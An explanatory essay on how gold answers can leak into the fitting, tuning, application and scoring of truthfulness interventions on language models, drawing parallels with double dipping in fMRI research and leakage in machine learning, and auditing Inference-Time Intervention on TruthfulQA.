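# Ground-truth leakage in truthfulness interventions on language models

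## What truthfulness interventions do and where correct answers can enter

A language model is a program that continues text, and some of its continuations are false. A *truthfulness intervention* is a change to the model's internal activity, its rule for choosing words or its stored weights, meant to make its answers correct more often. Researchers usually test such a change on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with correct answers already written (the *gold answers*). Marking requires the gold answers, but they can also enter the method itself, or enter the test in a form that helps the model. A higher score may then be poor evidence of how well the model answers questions. *Ground-truth leakage* means building or testing a method with information about the correct answers that nobody would have in real use.

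### From activations to words

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and the model's layers add to that vector one after another. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Its values at each step are among the model's *activations*, and papers often write $h$ for its value after a given layer.

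After the last layer the model multiplies the state at the final token by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$. The result is one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z = hW_U, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Washington State is" and the only possible continuations are Seattle, with a logit of 5, and Olympia, with a logit of 4 (invented numbers). Softmax gives Seattle 73% and Olympia 27%. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, the model wrongly answers Seattle, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. To correct this answer, an intervention has to raise Olympia's logit by more than 1 relative to Seattle's.

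### Steering, contrastive decoding and editing

Steering adds a vector to the state partway through the computation:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the *steering vector* and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A common choice for $v$ is the difference between the model's average state while reading true answers and its average state while reading false ones. Labels enter at this step, because computing the averages requires knowing which answers are true. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a version that scales the steering to the length of $h$. In all three models they tested, steering worked best close to the mean difference and less well along the direction that best *detects* true answers.

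The effect also depends on where the vector is added. Adding it after the last layer changes the logits to $hW_U + \alpha vW_U$, ignoring any final normalisation, so the shift is the same for every question. If it is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process the altered state, and the effect can vary from question to question.

Contrastive decoding leaves the states alone and works on the logits. It takes a second set of logits from a weaker source and subtracts them. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, write it as

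$$s = (1+\beta)\,s_{\text{expert}} - \beta\,s_{\text{amateur}}$$

If the weaker model (the "amateur") gives Seattle 5 and Olympia 1, then $\beta = 0.5$ leaves Seattle at 5 and raises Olympia to 5.5, so the answer changes to Olympia. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to make long passages of text less repetitive. In one of its examples, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of about three in a billion under the large model, yet it had the largest contrast because its probability under the small model was even lower. To prevent this, the method discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to factual accuracy by taking the second set of logits from an earlier layer of the same model, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers.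 Contrast with a weaker model does not reliably improve factual accuracy. O'Brien and Lewis found gains on reasoning tasks, but accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.

Editing changes the weights $W$ themselves. The editor picks a prompt $p$ and a target answer $o^*$, then looks for a small change $\Delta$ that makes the model produce the target:

$$W \rightarrow W + \Delta, \qquad \text{with } \Delta \text{ such that } P_{W+\Delta}(o^* \mid p) \text{ is high}$$

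Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, edit a single middle layer so that the model gives a chosen target answer. They first search for an output vector that leads the model to the target. They then solve for a weight change that makes the layer output this vector when the subject comes up, while disturbing the layer's other contents as little as possible. In their running example, the edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The algebra is the same whether the target is true or false, because the target $o^*$ is an input.

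### TruthfulQA

Much of the evidence about truthfulness interventions comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The team tested its first questions on that model and removed those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without this filter. The popular answer is therefore wrong more or less by design, so a method that pushed a model away from whatever people most often say could score higher without any access to the facts.

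In the main version of the test, the model writes a sentence and a human judges it. An answer is *truthful* if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100%. Answers are therefore also marked on whether they are *informative*. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, against 94% and 87% for a human participant. Those model figures are now out of date. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured baselines of 61% and 76% on the combined mark for two small models with ordinary instruction training and no intervention, though with different judges.

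Truthfulness and informativeness scores can move in opposite directions. When Sun raised the weight of the contrast in contrastive decoding from 0.1 to 2.0, truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on another set of factual questions, PopQA. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that it kept repeating. Steering rarely turned an error into a correct answer, even where the model could produce one. The method was meant to produce abstentions, so the lack of corrections isn't a failure, but anyone measuring truthfulness alone would count the abstentions as progress.

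Human marking is expensive, so Lin and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3 to mark answers. They trained this "GPT-judge" on about 6,900 reference answers they had written and 15,500 model answers that humans had marked. It agreed with human judgements 90–96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training.

In the multiple-choice version the model writes nothing. The tester computes the probability of each reference answer given the question. One score, MC1, awards a point if the single true option is more probable than each of four or five false ones. Another, MC2, is the share of probability that falls on the true answers:

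$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} P(a \mid q) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} P(a \mid q)}$$

Both measure a model's preference among prewritten answers, which is a weaker test than asking it to produce a correct one. The options can also reveal the answer, because several false ones may paraphrase each other and a model that sees them all together can pick the odd one out. *New, improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, introduced a two-option version to address this. Nearly all the models tested did better on it than on the longer lists, which suggests that the extra options had not helped much.

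Limiting each question to two options still leaves some clues to the correct answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Some of this difference is expected, since "no" is often the right reply to a misconception. But a steering vector fitted to these answers may capture a tendency to say no.

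### Elicited answers and supplied answers

Much of this work aims at *elicitation*, getting a model to state what its weights already encode. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that models consistently encode more factual knowledge than they express, though the size of the gap varies. In the extreme case, a model fully knew an answer by the study's definition but was very unlikely to generate it even once in repeated sampling.

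*Answer injection* also raises accuracy, but by putting information about the gold answers into the intervention or its test. With a lookup table of all 817 TruthfulQA answers, even a model that had learned nothing would get a perfect score.

Accuracy alone does not tell the two apart. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make a closely related point about fine-tuning, the further training of a model on examples. Eliciting a latent capability and teaching a new one can start from the same score and both raise it. They propose to count information instead:

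$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \; - \; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum is the total number of bits needed to encode the training labels, each encoded with the model as it stood just before training on that label. The second term is the number of bits the finished model would need to encode the labels of $n$ fresh examples. The difference measures how much the training labels taught the model about the task in general. It is near zero for random labels, because nothing learned from them carries over to new examples. Bringing out a latent capability may take very little information, less than teaching a missing one. The measure assumes that no test questions appear in training. If some do, $L_{\text{test}}$ is too low and the difference overstates how much the model learned about the task in general.

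### Where the gold answers get in

There are four points of entry:

1. Fitting the method. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, learn their steering directions from TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false.
2. Choosing its settings. Chuang and colleagues decide which range of layers DoLa should contrast by two-fold validation on TruthfulQA, comparing the scores that each range earns on part of the questions.
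3. Applying it to a question. A procedure that steers only the questions the unmodified model gets wrong must first look up the gold answer to each one.
4. Scoring the result. A test of an edited model may show it the opening tokens of the correct answer and ask only for the next token, a practice called teacher forcing.

Interventions differ widely in how much information about the correct answers they can let in. DoLa requires a choice among two to four ranges of layers, so each choice can carry at most two bits of information about the benchmark. A steering vector has thousands of fitted numbers, so it can carry far more. When a question has two options, one bit is enough to identify the correct one, so even a yes-or-no decision made separately for each question can reveal every answer.

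Truthfulness interventions can use labels legitimately. It is ordinary supervised learning to fit a method on some questions and test it on *held-out* ones, which played no part in fitting the method or making any choices about it. If the score rises, the method has learned something that applies to new questions. Model editing is meant to supply answers, so anyone who wants a model to name a new prime minister has to provide the name.

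Fitting a vector on half of TruthfulQA and testing it on the other half can support the claim that it improves answers to similar questions. The test can't by itself show that the model already knew the answers, because the vector may encode what gold answers on this benchmark tend to look like. Sadeghi and Becker chose directions on one held-out split and checked them on a second, but they acknowledge that they still could not separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of matching the test's distribution. Lin and colleagues had set a stricter rule for their baselines, which excluded any tuning of prompts or settings on TruthfulQA questions. A score from a tuned method can be legitimate, but it isn't directly comparable with theirs.

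Sun trained a small add-on that adjusts a model's logits. With training data that overlapped TruthfulQA by 27%, the add-on seemed to gain 7.5 points. When trained on a different benchmark, it gained 1.0 point, and on all 817 questions it scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model, a difference well within noise (p = 0.23). Memorised answers may have inflated the first figure, but the size of the inflation is uncertain because, in a second experiment in the same study, training with the same 27% overlap left the model 1.5 points worse than with no intervention. The firmer finding is that the add-on produced no detectable gain on the full benchmark when its training data came from elsewhere.

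## Circular analysis in brain imaging and leakage in machine learning

If a researcher tunes an intervention on a benchmark and then reports its score on the same questions, the score will tend to be too high. This happens even if the intervention does nothing, because tuning favors settings that scored well on those questions by chance. Brain-imaging researchers argued publicly about this kind of error in 2009. They called it *circular analysis* or *double dipping*, meaning that a researcher uses the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it.

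The error is easy to make in brain imaging because there are so many measurements. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Each image divides the brain into between 40,000 and 500,000 small cubes called *voxels*. Researchers can't discuss each one, so they pick out the voxels that respond to a task, or whose activity correlates with a personality score, and analyse those in more detail. Someone building a steering method similarly chooses among layers, steering strengths and ways of computing the vector.

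### High accuracy from random numbers

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how badly circular analysis can mislead. They had brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, carried information about the type of object and about the task.

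They used all the scans to select every voxel that responded differently to any two conditions (p < 0.001). They trained a simple classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the task and the type of object with over 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When they ran the same analysis on random numbers, the accuracy was about as high.

The split into training and test runs did not prevent circularity, because the team had already used the test runs to choose the voxels. This favoured voxels whose noise happened to line up with the conditions in the same way in both halves. When the team chose voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained statistically significant.

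Fitting weights has the same problem as choosing voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points into two groups, even if the points all come from the same distribution. The internal state of a large language model has thousands of dimensions. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on those states, could therefore sort a few hundred answers perfectly into "true" and "false" even if the labels were random, so its accuracy on the answers used to fit it is no evidence that the model represents truth.

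To find out how common double dipping was, the team read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong. In some, the circular result was probably a side issue or only slightly distorted.

### Correlations that were too high

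Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from the size of published results. Several studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and a measure of personality or emotion. One gave 0.96 for people's proneness to anxiety and their brain response to angry speech. Such figures are hard to reconcile with measurement error, which pulls an observed correlation towards zero:

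$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Reliability here means how closely repeated measurements agree. Vul and colleagues put it at no more than about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of about 0.75 on average (they give 0.74). A small study could exceed this by luck, but a great many studies reported higher correlations.

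Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles, asked the researchers how they had computed the correlations, and received replies for 53. In 28 of these studies, researchers had correlated every voxel with the questionnaire score, kept the voxels with high correlations and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and it produced correlations of around 0.8. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days for prices that matched temperatures at an Alaskan weather station. The set of best matches had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperatures.

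The same procedure can create a difference between two groups. In a study of jealousy by Takahashi and colleagues, activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the location because of its correlation in men, so the selection inflated only the men's figure. In much the same way, tuning an intervention on the test questions raises its score but not the score of the untuned baseline it is compared with.

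Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the criticised studies, some of which Lieberman had co-written. They argued that the studies drew their conclusions in a single step, by testing every voxel in the brain with a suitably strict threshold, and that the correlation reported afterwards only describes a result the test has already established. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, also thought the critique was overstated. They objected that its call for authors to retract or restate results cast suspicion on sound statistical methods.

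If the threshold was strict enough, the defence supports the claim that some correlation exists, but not the reported size of that correlation. In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that even their critics accepted that the figures were inflated. They also showed that researchers had relied on the size of the correlations. In one article, for example, researchers claimed that brain activity explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, against 16% for a questionnaire, but only the brain figure came from a circular analysis.

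Researchers disagreed about the size of the inflation. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that the average study had 18 subjects, not 10, and that noise alone would rarely produce a correlation of 0.8 in a sample that size. Vul and colleagues answered that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had 12 subjects on average and never more than 16. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the variation explained from 66% to 31%. One case can't establish the typical inflation, but it shows that a real relationship can lose half its apparent strength.

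### The salmon had a different problem

The best-known cautionary example from the same period is about a different mistake. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels and found 16 that were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest (p < 0.001), including some inside the salmon's brain cavity.

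At that threshold, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance, so 8,064 tests should give around eight false positives. Sixteen is not especially surprising, because the software smooths the image, which tends to make false positives cluster. When the team applied standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a much looser threshold of p = 0.25. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reviews similar checks that researchers have since run on neural networks with random weights.

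The salmon team ran thousands of tests with a threshold suited to a single test, and a stricter threshold solved the problem. Double dipping is a different error, in which researchers select voxels and then measure them again on the same data. The two are easy to confuse because both involve searching through many measurements.

A stricter threshold does not solve double dipping. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with a simulated brain region that was equally active in two conditions, A and B, and inactive in a third, D. They located the region by looking for voxels more active in A than in D, with a proper correction for the number of tests. Then they used the same data to compare A with B in those voxels. The true difference was zero, so about 5 of 100 simulations should have given a significant result at the 5% level, but 20 did. This happened because, at the edges of the region,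 the search tended to select voxels in which noise had increased the activity in A.

A study can make both mistakes. Vul and colleagues found articles whose authors believed their threshold gave fewer than one false positive per million voxels. With the settings of one such study, simulated noise produced at least one false finding in nearly every run.

### How much the best of many settings gains by luck

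The inflation from choosing the best setting is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose someone tries 50 settings of an intervention on two-option questions, and none of them has any effect. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the scores are independent. On $n$ questions, the standard deviation of a score is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 1.75 points for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed scores lies about 2.25 standard deviations above the true value on average. The best setting will therefore appear to gain about 11 points on 100 questions and about 4 points on 817, with no real improvement at all.

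Real settings are rarely independent. Two similar steering strengths will give mostly the same answers, so they will be lucky or unlucky together. If every pair of scores has the same correlation $\rho$, the expected gain becomes

$$2.25\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

because luck that all settings share can't affect which of them wins. With $\rho = 0.8$, the gain from luck falls to 5 points on 100 questions and just under 2 on 817.

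The same example shows why correcting for the number of tests isn't enough when the size of an effect matters. Suppose now that all 50 settings raise accuracy from 50% to 55%. On 100 questions, if the settings' scores are independent, the best setting will score about 66% on average. A one-sided test corrected for 50 comparisons requires about 65.5%, so it will often pass. We would then correctly conclude that it helps, but its apparent gain of 16 points would be about three times the real gain of 5.

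Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit that also covers messier searches, in which a researcher looks at some results, changes course and looks again. Let $\phi$ stand for all the scores that the researcher might have reported, and $T$ for the choice of which one to report. If chance variation in each score has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

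$$|\text{average bias}| \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(T;\phi)}$$

The quantity $I(T;\phi)$ is the *mutual information* between the choice and the scores. It measures how much the choice depends on chance variation in the scores. If the researcher fixed the choice in advance or made it on separate data, both the mutual information and the bias are zero.

When someone picks the best of 50 equally good settings, $I$ is the natural logarithm of 50, or 3.9. The bound is then $2.8\,\sigma$, about 14 points on 100 questions and 5 points on 817. The actual averages are somewhat lower, at 11 and 4 points, and the gap narrows as the number of settings grows. DoLa's choice of layers carries at most two bits, or 1.4 nats, the unit used in the formula. Making such a choice and reporting the winning score on the same 817 questions would inflate that score by at most 3 points on average.

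The bound is uninformative when a procedure uses the gold answers to pick one of two options for every question. With 817 such choices, it rises to 59 points, which is more than the 50 points between guessing and a perfect score. A longer benchmark wouldn't help, because every added question brings another choice. For a fitted steering vector, the information is usually hard to calculate, so testing on new questions is more practical than using the bound.

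### Keeping the choice and the measurement apart

The critics of 2009 proposed two kinds of remedy. The first is to select by a rule that is independent of the result, such as picking a brain region by its anatomy. The equivalent for steering would be to fix the layer before looking at any scores. The second is to select on one set of data and measure on another. Vul and colleagues recommended using half of each subject's scanning runs to find the voxels and the other half to measure the correlation.

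Splitting the data leaves less of it for each job. *Cross-validation* gets round this by dividing the data into several parts and letting each part serve as the test set in turn. As Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress, the researcher must then repeat the selection from scratch every time, without the part that is currently the test set. When the selection itself uses cross-validation, the procedure has two levels, and statisticians call it *nested cross-validation*. With the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 50 settings to choose from, it could go like this:

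1. Divide the questions into five groups of about 163, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 654 questions into five parts. For each setting, fit the intervention on four parts and score it on the fifth, until every part has served as the test.
3. Take the setting with the best average, refit the intervention on all 654 questions, and score it once on the group set aside.
4. Repeat the whole process with each of the other groups set aside, and average the five scores.

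This takes 1,250 fits for the inner comparisons, plus five final fits. The average estimates how well the procedure, including the choice of setting, would do on new questions of the same kind. It isn't the score of any single steering vector, since each round may produce a different one. The protection also ends if the researcher changes the method after a disappointing result and reruns everything on the same questions, because the outer scores have then influenced the choice.

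### Leakage in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers treat double dipping as one form of *leakage*. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, created by the way someone collected, sampled or prepared the data. They sort it into eight types under three headings:

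- **Poor separation of training and test data.** There may be no separate test set at all. Researchers may also prepare the data, or choose which inputs to use, before setting the test data aside. Or the same example may appear in both sets.
- **Inputs that the model should not have.** One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- **A test set that doesn't match the claim.** A model meant to predict the future may have trained on later data than its test set contains. Training and test examples may be related, such as two images from one patient. Or the test examples may be unrepresentative, as when a study of autism leaves out borderline cases.

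Published counts of affected papers differ because Kapoor and Narayanan have revised them. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave 329 papers in 17 fields, and the journal version a year later gave 294. The running list on the project's Princeton University website, which has the same title, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These figures are compiled from other researchers' reviews, so they depend on which papers those researchers examined and cannot give the share of all machine-learning papers with leakage. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total of about 650 is a vast underestimate.

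They also examined one field closely. Of 12 papers on predicting civil wars that shared their code and data, four claimed that complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using training and test data together, and 95% of the values in the test set were missing. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models lost their advantage in three of the papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

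The leaks affected the simple models too, but the complex ones looked better because they exploited the false patterns more effectively. A comparison between two methods can therefore be wrong even if both had the same access to leaked information.

### Which leaks matter

The taxonomy sorts leaks by how they arise, which is little guide to how much harm they do. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured the harm by adding leaks on purpose. They predicted age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test from brain scans of children and young people, using measures of how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. They first built an analysis without leaks, then added five leaks one at a time and compared the results across four datasets.

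The table gives the results for the smallest dataset, which had about 400 to 600 participants. The first row is the correlation between predicted and actual values without leakage, and the others show how much each leak changed it.

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing inputs with the test data included | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
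| Duplicating 20% of participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
| Splitting families between training and test | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusting for scanning site on all data | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Adjusting for background variables on all data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Leakage inflated the results most when the scans had little real predictive power. The scans had essentially no ability to predict attention problems, yet leaky selection of inputs produced a correlation of 0.48. Age was easy to predict without leakage, and the same error barely changed the result.

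Some leaks made almost no difference, and one made the results look worse, but the same leaks may not be harmless elsewhere. Splitting families between training and test data had little effect partly because most participants had no relatives in the dataset. When the team used only twins from a larger dataset, the inflation rose to between 0.02 and 0.04. Adjusting for the scanning site on all the data was harmless here, but filling in missing values on all the data severely distorted the results of the civil war study. Both steps prepare training and test data together, but the second passed far more information between them.

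The effect of leakage also depended on sample size. Leaky selection of inputs affected the dataset with nearly 8,000 participants the least. In samples of only 100, the effect of a leak could vary widely from run to run. Splitting families, for example, changed the correlation for reasoning by anywhere from −0.34 to +0.25.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also found that, after leaky selection, the models' weights on the brain connections had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.72 with those from the correct analysis. A model that looked accurate could therefore give a misleading picture of which connections matter. Researchers who use the test questions to choose a layer run a similar risk when they explain where a language model represents truth.

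These results suggest particular caution about small gains on small benchmarks, but we can't use them to calculate a correction for truthfulness interventions. The study used simple linear models, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more vulnerable because they can memorise data. The study also left out leakage from tuning a model's settings, which is probably the closest match to choosing a steering strength on the test questions.

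Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including a *lockbox* (a set of data that nobody touches until the final evaluation) and testing on a separate dataset. The separate dataset is the harder test. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a blind competition to identify autism from brain scans. The best entries reached an AUC of about 0.80 on the competition's hidden data, but 0.72 on data from another site.

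### From the taxonomy to truthfulness interventions

Most of the eight types have a counterpart in steering, decoding or editing. The examples below are illustrations, and the last column shows where gold answers or other test information would enter.

| Type of leakage | Example in a truthfulness intervention | Entry point |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test set | Fitting a steering vector on all the questions used to score it | Fitting |
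| Preparing all data together | Standardising activations with averages that include the test questions | Fitting |
| Choosing inputs on all data | Picking the layer that does best on the test questions | Choosing settings |
| Duplicates | Training data that overlaps the benchmark, such as the 27% overlap in Sun's experiment | Fitting |
| Inputs the model should not have | Looking up the gold answer before deciding whether to steer, or showing the model the start of the correct answer | Applying the method, or scoring it |
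| Training on later data | Testing forecasts with a vector fitted on later events | Fitting |
| Related examples | Putting two answers to one question on opposite sides of the split | Fitting |
| Unrepresentative test set | Judging performance on everyday questions by questions chosen because a model failed them | None |

An unrepresentative test set can make a result misleading without giving the method any answers, so it falls outside the narrower meaning of ground-truth leakage. Preparing training and test data together may also involve no gold answers. Standardising activations, for example, uses the test questions but not their labels, so it will often do less harm than choosing a layer by its test score. Related examples are easy to overlook on TruthfulQA, because each question comes with several true and false reference answers. Splitting these answers at random would put the same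 question on both sides, just as splitting images at random can put the same patient on both sides, so all the answers to a question have to stay together.

Carefully splitting the data prevents most of the leaks that enter during fitting and tuning, but it doesn't help when a method uses the gold answer to the question it is answering. Even if the steering vector came from separate questions and nested cross-validation chose its strength, the decision about when to apply it would still depend on that answer.

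For inputs of this kind, Kapoor and Narayanan instead ask researchers for an argument. Their *model info sheet*, a 21-question form, requires researchers to justify each input, or group of inputs, that a model uses. Readers can verify the answers only if they also have the code and data. For a truthfulness intervention, the researcher would list every input the method uses on a new question and explain how a user who doesn't know the answer could provide each one.

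## Fitting and tuning a steering method on benchmark answers

Much of the later steering work on TruthfulQA starts from Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to elicit knowledge a model already has but doesn't express. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, probes on the activations distinguished true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model wrote true answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a probe can get about half its answers right by guessing, which rarely works in free text. ITI can still be judged on its results, and the first thing to check is which gold answers it uses.

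### Inference-Time Intervention step by step

ITI acts on *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads each, 1,024 in total, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. Li and colleagues split the questions into a development half and a test half.

| Step | Gold answers used |
|---|---|
| Pair each question with each of its reference answers and label the pair true or false (5,918 pairs) | All, to build the dataset |
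| Record every head's output at the last token of each pair, and train one probe per head on four fifths of the development data | Development half |
| Rank the heads by probe accuracy on the remaining fifth and keep the best $K$ | Development half |
| For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average on true ones | Development half |
| Choose $K$ and the steering strength $\alpha$ | 81 questions, which also appear in the final test |
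| Steer the model while it answers a test question | None |
| Mark the answer | Test half, as any marking must |

The two halves then swap roles, so the pooled results cover all 817 questions. During steering, layer $l$ computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_l^h\left(a_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

Here $a_l^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $Q_l^h$ converts it back to the size of the residual stream. The direction $\theta_l^h$ is zero for heads outside the best $K$, and $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. Li and colleagues chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$.

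Test questions leak only through the choice of $K$ and $\alpha$, and the effect is small. The sweep used about 41 questions for fitting and 41 for comparing settings. Suppose the winning setting scored 20 points too high by chance on the 41 comparison questions. Those questions make up 5% of the final test, so the reported score would be too high by about one point.

The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. Always answering "false" would score about 56%, because the benchmark has more false answers than true ones, and picking the best of 1,024 useless probes would add only about 5 points by luck. Li and colleagues describe a random split of question–answer pairs, so answers to the same question may have ended up on both sides of the split and raised the accuracy a little. Even so, some heads clearly carry information that separates the benchmark's true answers from its false ones. That information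 could be about whether the answers are true or about how they are written.

### What ITI gained

ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, and raised the score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The multiple-choice gains were much smaller, at 3.1 and 4.1 points.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain ITI's results. Fitting ITI on only 5% of the questions gave LLaMA-7B a score of 43.5%, about the same as fitting it on half. This comparison is rough because the test protocols differed and repeated runs varied by about 5 points, but Li and colleagues also found that truthfulness levelled off early as they added training questions. Forty questions contain almost none of the facts needed to answer the other 777, so the steering vector must capture something that many true answers on the benchmark have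 in common.

Putting the same labelled data in the prompt was much simpler and worked better. When Li and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with example questions and answers from TruthfulQA, it scored 49.5%, against 43.5% with ITI and 51.4% with both. On multiple choice, the examples raised accuracy from 25.7% to 32.5%, while ITI fitted on 5% of the questions reached only 25.9%. The comparison may favour prompting, because the main text lists 5% of the benchmark for each method but an appendix lists 10% for the prompt. It still suggests that anyone with a few dozen labelled answers should try putting them in the prompt before building a steering method.

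Lin and colleagues trained GPT-judge, the automatic marker, partly on TruthfulQA's reference answers, and ITI computes its directions from those same answers. Steering could make a model's answers resemble the reference answers in style, which might raise their GPT-judge scores. Li and colleagues checked some answers by hand without knowing which were steered. They found that GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness but did not favour either steered or unsteered answers. Some individual answers are still marked wrongly. Their appendix lists "Winters in London and New York are similar" as an answer that steering corrected, although the gold answer is that New York is colder and has more snow.

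Transfer to other datasets is the best evidence that ITI learned more than patterns specific to TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA to three other datasets without further tuning. On Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TriviaQA, they tested whether the model gave a higher probability to the true answer than to a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The third dataset was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

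| | LLaMA-7B | With ITI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% | 4.5 |

Li and colleagues call the first two gains "not large", but the gain on TruthfulQA itself was only 3.1 points when also measured by multiple choice. By that comparison, most of the effect carried over. Their results don't show whether the large gains in written answers also carry over, because they did not test written answers on the other datasets.

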